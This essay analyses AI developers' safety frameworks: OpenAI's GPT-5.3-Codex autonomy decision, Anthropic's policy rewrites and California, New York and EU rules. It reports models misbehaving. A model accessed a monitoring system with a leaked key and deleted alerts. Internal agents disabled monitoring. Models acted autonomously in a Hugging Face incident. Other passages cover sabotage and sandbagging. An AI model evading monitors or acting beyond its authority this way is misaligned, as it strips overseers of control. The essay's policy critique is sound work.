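Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and TerminalBench was a poor basis for that decision. OpenAI described no study linking a model's TerminalBench score to what the model can do over a long period without supervision. It said it had no threshold, and it did not explain whether the test was more likely to overstate or understate autonomy.

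The score was not reassuring either. thezvi reports 77.3 percent on TerminalBench 2.0, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day. It is odd to cite a test on which the model beat its predecessor and a leading competitor as evidence that it lacks an ability, although a model can be very good at command-line tasks and still be unable to run a long attack by itself.

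OpenAI's system card contains other evidence that points toward autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body with early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, observed that the model was still making meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (small pieces of text). In a Cyber Range scenario with unreliable communication channels, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen that could reliably keep the attack going. OpenAI took this as a sign of stronger "long-horizon control" and wrote that the Cyber Range results as a whole suggested improved long-horizon autonomy.

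In another scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used the key to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this route, the model tried similar ones without success. The network was simulated, and the model had instructions to attack it. Still, the framework warns about getting around monitoring in its row for High hacking ability.

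There was also evidence on the other side. When the model gave up on challenges set by the security firm Irregular, or asked for hints against its instructions, the testers had to tell it to continue. It also failed CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages and recover when something goes wrong. The government testers were experts who used the model to look for flaws in software, so they may have directed some of the work during those tens of hours.

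The CyScenarioBench result was probably better evidence of a lack of autonomy than any TerminalBench result. But OpenAI did not cite it for that purpose, and it had not convinced the company that the model was below High in hacking.

OpenAI's definitions make its position harder to defend. OpenAI defines a model with long-range autonomy as one that can act alone for long enough to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. One way to reach High hacking ability is to automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can do this has most of what long-range autonomy requires. It could still lack long-range autonomy, though OpenAI did not argue this. The attacks might be short, or longer ones might depend on deceiving people, which the definition of autonomy includes where necessary.

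OpenAI used different standards for the two abilities. It asked whether it could rule out hacking ability, but for autonomy it wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model possessed it. Although OpenAI presented the autonomy decision as based on substitute evidence, the decision worked much like the lenient default. thezvi praised the company's decision on hacking and argued that it should have treated autonomy the same way. When OpenAI's Noam Brown criticized Anthropic for the ad hoc way it had decided to release Opus 4.6, Calvin thought the criticism was valid but asked why it did not apply at least as much to OpenAI's decision on autonomy.

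Apollo Research's work on the same model gave OpenAI another reason for caution. Apollo warned that the model's improved ability to sabotage AI research might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. The case for leaving out the misalignment safeguards was largely such an argument.

OpenAI had not ruled out long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though none of this proves that the model had it. If an unresolved condition counts as met, OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. Whether to count such a condition as met therefore matters more here than the argument about the framework's wording.

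### Clarifying a rule at the moment of release

OpenAI deserves some credit for pointing out the problem when it could have applied its preferred reading without telling anyone. thezvi worried that SB 53 in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

The timing is harder to defend. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for hacking in the near future. It then had more than two months to check what crossing the threshold would require. Its framework also has a procedure for changes, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides. In the system card note, OpenAI only promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions, and no new version seems to have appeared before it released GPT-6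 Astra seven months later.

A late clarification has the same weakness as a cut-off chosen after the test. By the day of the release, OpenAI knew that the model had passed all its hacking thresholds and that its internal monitoring was not good enough for a Safeguards Report, so it knew which reading would let it keep using the model internally without new safeguards. The duty concerned internal use, which had begun before the release. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI clarified the rule after it should already have complied.

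A company should be free to correct unclear wording for future models, but for the model it is about to release, it would be fairer to follow the stricter reading until the change has gone through the normal procedure. Nobody could make OpenAI do this. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the case that draws on the Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships.

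### Renewed criticism and the California lawsuit

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought this clearly demonstrated long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes no direct reply from OpenAI to Johnston. The company said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

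The incident undermined OpenAI's defense for the newer models involved, though it does not settle the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was already treating one of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in hacking. If that model also had long-range autonomy, its large-scale internal use required the misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's reading. The incident came less than six months after the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. Because a finding that a model is not yet autonomous may be out of date by the next release, a developer that relies on proxies should have to re-establish it for each release.

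In February, the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta took the first public step in August, when he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

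Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit makes two claims, under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is very close to the danger the framework describes for autonomous models with High hacking ability, and it concerns internal deployment, not just a test.

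OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No regulator is known to have decided whether OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

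### An upper bound that errs toward caution

OpenAI's framework has a better rule for sandbagging, which is also a Research Category without a threshold. If the company cannot overcome the sandbagging, it plans to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging, instead of the measured score.

Let *a* be the score that a model would get if it did its best, and *T* the indicative threshold. A conservative upper bound, *U*, is a number that the developer is confident *a* does not exceed. If *U* is below *T*, then *a* must be too, and the developer can rule out the capability on this test without knowing *a*. If *U* is at or above *T*, the developer should treat the capability as still possible.

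Suppose a model scores 45 percent on a test with an indicative threshold of 60, and its developer suspects sandbagging. If good evidence shows that sandbagging lowers the score by at most 10 points, the upper bound is 55 and the model is below the threshold. If sandbagging could lower the score by 20 points, the upper bound is 65 and the developer cannot conclude that the model is below the threshold. The model's real score might be only 50, and the developer would then add safeguards that the model did not need. But if the bound is sound, the developer will not release a dangerous model by mistake.

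A proxy gives no such protection if it may err either way. Suppose M scores 45 percent on a related test, and the developer knows only that scores on this test are too high for some models and too low for others. M's real ability could then be on either side of the threshold. If the developer could show that the scores are never more than 10 points too low, adding 10 points would again give an upper bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommended a safety buffer of this kind, large enough to cover what better techniques, and perhaps better tests, would reveal, and noted that OpenAI's framework did not mention one.

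Adding points to a TerminalBench score would not have solved OpenAI's problem, however. A sandbagging model may hold back on a test of the right ability, but TerminalBench measures a different ability, so even a perfect score would not show how long a model can work toward a harmful goal by itself. OpenAI needed tasks that any dangerously autonomous model would be able to do, such as sustaining a simulated attack for ten hours without help. If a model failed those tasks despite serious efforts to get its best performance, OpenAI would have a good reason to leave out the extra safeguards.

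Even without such a test, OpenAI could have set a rough upper bound on how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work without supervision. The government testers had seen it make progress over tens of hours, so a cautious developer would have assumed it could work unsupervised for that long. That is enough time for a serious attack, since the one on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Had OpenAI made that assumption, it could not have ruled out long-range autonomy, and it would have needed the misalignment safeguards before using the model widely inside the company.

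## Suspending, narrowing or rewriting the commitment

A developer that has neither a test nor good substitute evidence can also change the commitment. It can suspend the duty to evaluate, keep the risk out of its binding commitments, or rewrite the policy. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have done all three since 2023, sometimes for good reasons.

### The sixfold buffer

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test models so that it would get a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. It wanted this margin because it planned to test only after every fourfold increase. Anthropic turned out not to know how to keep this promise. It knew that it was working out parts of the scheme as it went, and in the policy it compared this to "building the airplane while flying it."

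To design a test with such a buffer, a developer has to predict how fast the dangerous ability will grow. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50 percent on some test, and scores rise by 10 points with every fourfold increase in compute. A sixfold increase then adds about 13 points, so the developer has to set the warning at 37 percent. A model that scores 36 percent will score about 46 percent at the next test, which is above the warning but still below the dangerous level.

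Suppose that scores actually rise by 20 points with every fourfold increase. The model still scores 36 percent and sets off no warning, but it reaches 56 percent before the next test. The developer should have set the warning at 24 percent. A developer that cannot tell the two growth rates apart cannot know which warning score gives a sixfold buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company counted this among a few instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of its requirements. The others were evaluations that it finished three days late, a change to its autonomy tests without a matching change to the policy,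 and tests that lacked some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

Anthropic judged that all these shortfalls posed minimal risk. On the missing buffer, it argued that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That argument was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it relied on a forecast that the smooth improvement would continue. The missing buffer was also a more serious failure than a three-day delay in testing, which still yields a result, because without a known buffer the warning may come too late.

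The next version of the policy took effect on the day of the admission. Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It said the science was not yet mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently, and called doing so an aspirational goal. It also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The new version was stricter in one respect, since Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

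In practice, Anthropic could keep training and releasing models while its duty to establish a buffer in that one domain was on hold. Outsiders seem to have learned of this pause only on the day the duty was removed, too late to ask how the company planned to compensate for it. The policy's changelog lists no reinstatement of the buffer since then.

A developer in this position could announce the problem when it arises and test more often until the problem is solved. In the example, if the developer tested after every doubling of compute, the model that scored 36 percent would score 46 percent at its next test even at the faster growth rate. The developer would catch it without needing a correct prediction. More frequent tests take time away from building better ones, which was Anthropic's complaint about the three-month interval, but they serve part of the buffer's intended purpose.

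### Leaving the risk outside the commitment

OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids promises of this kind by making "measurable" one of its five criteria for a tracked capability. The other four are that the capability could plausibly lead to harm, that the harm would be severe, that it could not be caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and that it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that meets these four can still have no threshold if nobody has a good test for it.

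OpenAI then does not have to test each major release for that danger or have specific safeguards ready beforehand. Its promises to publish evaluation results and work with outside evaluators also cover only tracked capabilities. OpenAI must still do the work it promised on threat models and tests for the Research Categories. It also reviews each category periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the results justify changing the framework. None of these duties has a set date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure these capabilities at all.

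The framework also lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. If a model can undermine its safeguards and has High capability in a tracked category, the case for those safeguards has to hold up despite that ability. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. For autonomous replication, the potential response is to make it a tracked category. But a tracked category needs a good test, so OpenAI would first have to finish the work whose absence put the capability on the research list. (The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose partly because long-range autonomy was on this list and had no threshold.)

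OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The company sets three risk tiers for hacking and three for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, where the harm may depend on many accounts acting together, but less sense for a model that could manipulate the company's own staff, who use it before the public does.

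The same document does have three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Except where they concern AI self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too and says they may change substantially. A Tier 2 model is broadly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's tests of Astra found some ability of this kind, at least when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to Tier 2, so whether Astra belongs in it matters less than it should. The company promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable. It must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material update, including changes to the exploratory tiers.

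Narrowing a commitment in this way is honest, since the company promises only what it thinks it can do. But being unable to measure a danger does not reduce it, and the developer has no duty unless it builds the test. Outsiders cannot accuse it of missing an evaluation, as they could with Anthropic's buffer. A framework could instead attach a simpler duty to risks that nobody can test for. OpenAI's argument about manipulation suggests that a developer could promise a set amount of monitoring after release and publish the findings.

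### What Anthropic rewrote in February 2026

In its second policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

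| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Protection of the weights against theft by states | Anthropic's own duty at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic makes an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks of misalignment | No duty at this level; the next threshold is much higher |
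| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Account of the risks | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports that also assess the overall risk |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

The new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for work Anthropic can do, such as starting ambitious "moonshot" research on security, finding more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do, and keeping central records of important development work that AI can search for signs of trouble. By April, Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic can grade its progress on goals like these even when nobody can measure a model's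 capabilities, which is an advantage. But the goals don't measure how dangerous a model is, so Anthropic could reach all of them and still have a model that needs better protection. If it misses a goal, it has to report this but does not have to stop anything.

The Risk Reports are supposed to cover that gap. In them, Anthropic has to say whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

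Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: there was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher capability levels. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which considered the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

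In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Of the arguments for dropping the duty to pause, only the zone of ambiguity concerns measurement, and it does not justify the change on its own. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a developer can apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The support for the change comes from the argument about competition, which would apply even if evaluations were perfect.

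Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and they require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply and will have to use its judgment. It would need to know about its competitors' unreleased models, which are even harder to assess than its own, and the text does not require it to delay if that evidence is missing.

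### Broken promise or overdue honesty?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, they write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI that gives their own views. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

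In 2023, the old promise also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as previously starting with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

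They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and replaced it, which is the option they prefer. They still think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

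The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much harsher. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word, but argued that it had still broken promises that people had relied on. As evidence, he quoted the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic of the first policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and was glad to see it go, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

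According to thezvi, almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. His complaint is about what Anthropic gained from the promise. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary policies when governments were more open to regulation. If that is right, Anthropic withdrew the promise when it threatened to become hard to keep, having already benefited from it.

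Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models, and denied that this was a U-turn. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded more in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that the first policy and many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. But he also saw some success in the outcome, because the voluntary policies were meant to test whether such commitments worked before they became law, and setting precise thresholds years in advance had turned out to be extremely hard.

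That is a good defense of the experiment, and it fits Karnofsky's early description of these policies as prototypes, but it is a weaker defense of how Anthropic described the experiment to others while it was running. Thomas also recalled that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. Companies need time to draft, but during that time outsiders were relying on a policy that Anthropic was thinking of replacing.

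Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. Their position is compatible with thezvi's, because it implies that the old promise gave false assurance, which is what thezvi objected to.

None of the later versions up to July 2026 restored the duty to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause when it sees fit, but it is not obliged to. Version 3.2 partly addresses the complaint about self-grading, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

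Anthropic also kept revising the threshold for automated AI research, which it admits has been difficult to pin down. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools double it back to normal. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met, because the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The overall pace is also easier to observe than what the pace would have been without AI tools. However, this reading makes the threshold harder to reach.

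### Changes that nobody explained

Anthropic at least gave its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This finding rests on xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that updated their frameworks during the main analysis. The paper scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

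In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but later said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It replaced this with substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates." It had also said that it would update its safety cases after testing and new threat analysis, but later said that it may update them if monitoring after release shows a need.

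Google DeepMind may have dropped the doubling because nobody could measure it reliably, which would be much the same problem Anthropic had. Readers cannot tell whether this was the reason, and the vaguer wording gives them less to check. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might also simplify its public text while making its internal practice stricter. They recommend changelogs that give reasons, and in a later update to the study they cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as proof that a company can explain its changes.

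Two companies are too few to show an industry trend. Explaining a change lets outsiders judge it, but does not make it a good change. Many who read Anthropic's explanation judged the change harshly.

### Correction or release

A revision is an honest correction if it fixes the part that failed and leaves the rest alone. When Anthropic could not establish a sixfold buffer, it had good reason to change its testing but not to weaken its safeguards, and in 2024 it did not use the problem to justify weakening them. A developer that drops a safeguard because a test doesn't work needs a further reason, such as cost or competition, and should state it. By this standard, version 3.0 is partly a correction. Its Risk Reports address the failure of simple thresholds, but it ended the duty to pause in response to competitors.

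Timing is the other main sign. Anthropic says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, which seems true for the strictest safeguards but less true for AI research. By the time of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. If it had been unable to rule this out for the next model, it would have had to make an affirmative case. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic removed both the threshold and that requirement. The practical loss may be small, because the sabotage reports and Risk Reports cover much of the same material. But Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, only to describe them and explain why it is going ahead.

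Anthropic made similar changes in 2025. In late March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In mid-May, it added to the kinds of insiders whose theft of model weights ASL-3 security did not have to prevent. It argued that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal the weights. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same May, so each change loosened its commitments shortly before it had to meet them.

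A developer could avoid this suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. OpenAI did the opposite when it clarified its framework in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that benefited. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so a model could be subject to a duty one day and free of it the next. A notice period of three months would prevent that. When the old rule does harm during that period, for instance by forcing teams to rush their tests, the developer should be able to change the testing rule at once, as long as it keeps the old safeguards until the period ends.

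## Who must prove what under AI laws and proposals

Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides what follows from an inconclusive evaluation. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, can take away part of that decision. Few of them specify what happens when nobody can perform an evaluation, but each has a consequence in practice, because one side has to lose when there isn't enough evidence.

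### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is not good enough, and the standard of proof determines how good it has to be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person who sues has the burden but only needs to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

In the earlier example, M had a 40 percent chance of having the dangerous capability after it passed the test. If the government must show that M more likely than not has the capability, it cannot do so, and the developer may release M without extra safeguards. If the developer must instead show that M more likely than not lacks the capability, it can do so, because the chance of that is 60 percent, and it may still release M. Moving the burden changes the result only if the standard rises too. If the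 developer must be 90 percent sure that M lacks the capability, it cannot release M without extra safeguards after M passes the test. It can if M fails, because failing lowers the chance that M has the capability to about 5 percent.

The burden of proof matters much more when there is no test. Before testing, the estimated chance that M had the capability was 30 percent, but that was an informed guess, which a court or regulator is unlikely to accept as proof. Whoever has the burden then loses, even under a low standard.

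### California enforces the developer's own rule

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards "based on the results" of those assessments. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

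SB 53 does not address assessments that produce no usable result, so a developer may proceed without an adequate evaluation unless its own framework forbids this. If the framework requires safeguards until the developer has ruled a capability out, SB 53 makes that requirement legally binding. But if the framework requires safeguards only once the developer determines that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer does not have to apply them while the threshold remains unmeasured.

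Only the state's Attorney General, who must prove that the developer broke its framework, can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A violation is easier to prove when the framework is precise, so a developer that writes down a clear, strict default takes on more legal risk than one that leaves the question open. The allegation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on wording that could be read two ways.

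SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose M's developer never ran the expert study but announces that its evaluations found no dangerous capability. That may be literally true and still mislead people who assume the study took place. If the developer says it could not do the study and relied on the quick questions, it probably does not violate the prohibition. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. This makes a missing evaluation harder to hide, but neither rule requires developers to perform it.

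The effect of a law also depends on which document it covers. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real." OpenAI likewise has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. If a company puts its strict default only in the voluntary document, the law may not require the company to follow that default, although a false statement about the document could still be illegal.

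A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have helped with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, but it still lets a developer apply a new rule to a model before explaining the change.

California could fix much of this by requiring every framework to state what the developer will do if an assessment is missing or inconclusive. Developers could still choose a lenient default, but they would have to do so publicly and before they knew which model would benefit.

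### New York, from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act mainly requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, which is nearly the same as California's requirement.

The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove its case, but it could have argued that releasing a powerful model without an adequate evaluation was itself unreasonable. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports,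 and the amended act follows California's approach. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Hochul's concern about specificity was valid, since there is no agreed definition of an unreasonable risk from an AI model. But the prohibition would have applied regardless of what the developer wrote in its own framework, and the amended act contains nothing to replace it.

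New York may still end up regulating more strictly than California, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. The department might be able to specify what developers must do when they cannot assess a threshold.

Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks. If that is right, the laws will mostly enforce whatever default rules the companies choose.

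### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." A developer can apparently comply by running a poor test if no better one exists. The safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds much more. Signing the Code gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

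A signatory to the Code divides each major risk into tiers, which must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must account for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that might fail. It is similar to the conservative upper bound that OpenAI uses for sandbagging, but the Code applies it to the whole assessment.

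A signatory to the Code may proceed with development, release or use only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable." This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer. If M's quick questions are inconclusive and the expert study is impossible, the developer has no basis for saying that M is below the dangerous tier. It must then add safeguards that would make the risk acceptable even if M has the capability, restrict the release, or hold M back and assess it again. This amounts to the strict default, although the Code never uses that term.

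The Code also covers one kind of missing evaluation. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but a developer that searches early and cannot find qualified ones may go ahead without them. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The rule therefore excuses the missing evaluation without treating the lack of evidence as a sign of safety. It also says what counts as a search, for example a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A similar rule could cover a missing laboratory study.

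The Code's weak point is that it lets developers decide whether a risk is acceptable without specifying how confident they must be. A company in a hurry could decide on weak evidence. But it must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a detailed justification that covers the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so the Office can at least see how strong the evidence was.

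The duties behind the Code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can ask a provider to add safeguards based on its own evaluation only if that evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

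The burden of proof therefore shifts: a developer has to justify going ahead, but once it has gone ahead, the Commission has to make the case against it. If nobody knows how to test for a capability, the Commission will also have trouble raising a substantiated concern. The negligence requirement makes sense, however, because a developer that tried seriously to build a test and failed should not be fined for lacking one. It still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model.

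### Federal proposals in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with two proposals from Anthropic: a draft bill that leaked in October and a plan that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November.

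| Proposal | Who evaluates | When the government may block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Release requires approval first | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders are also possible | Discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
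| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The model is dangerous, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated in Congress, not introduced |
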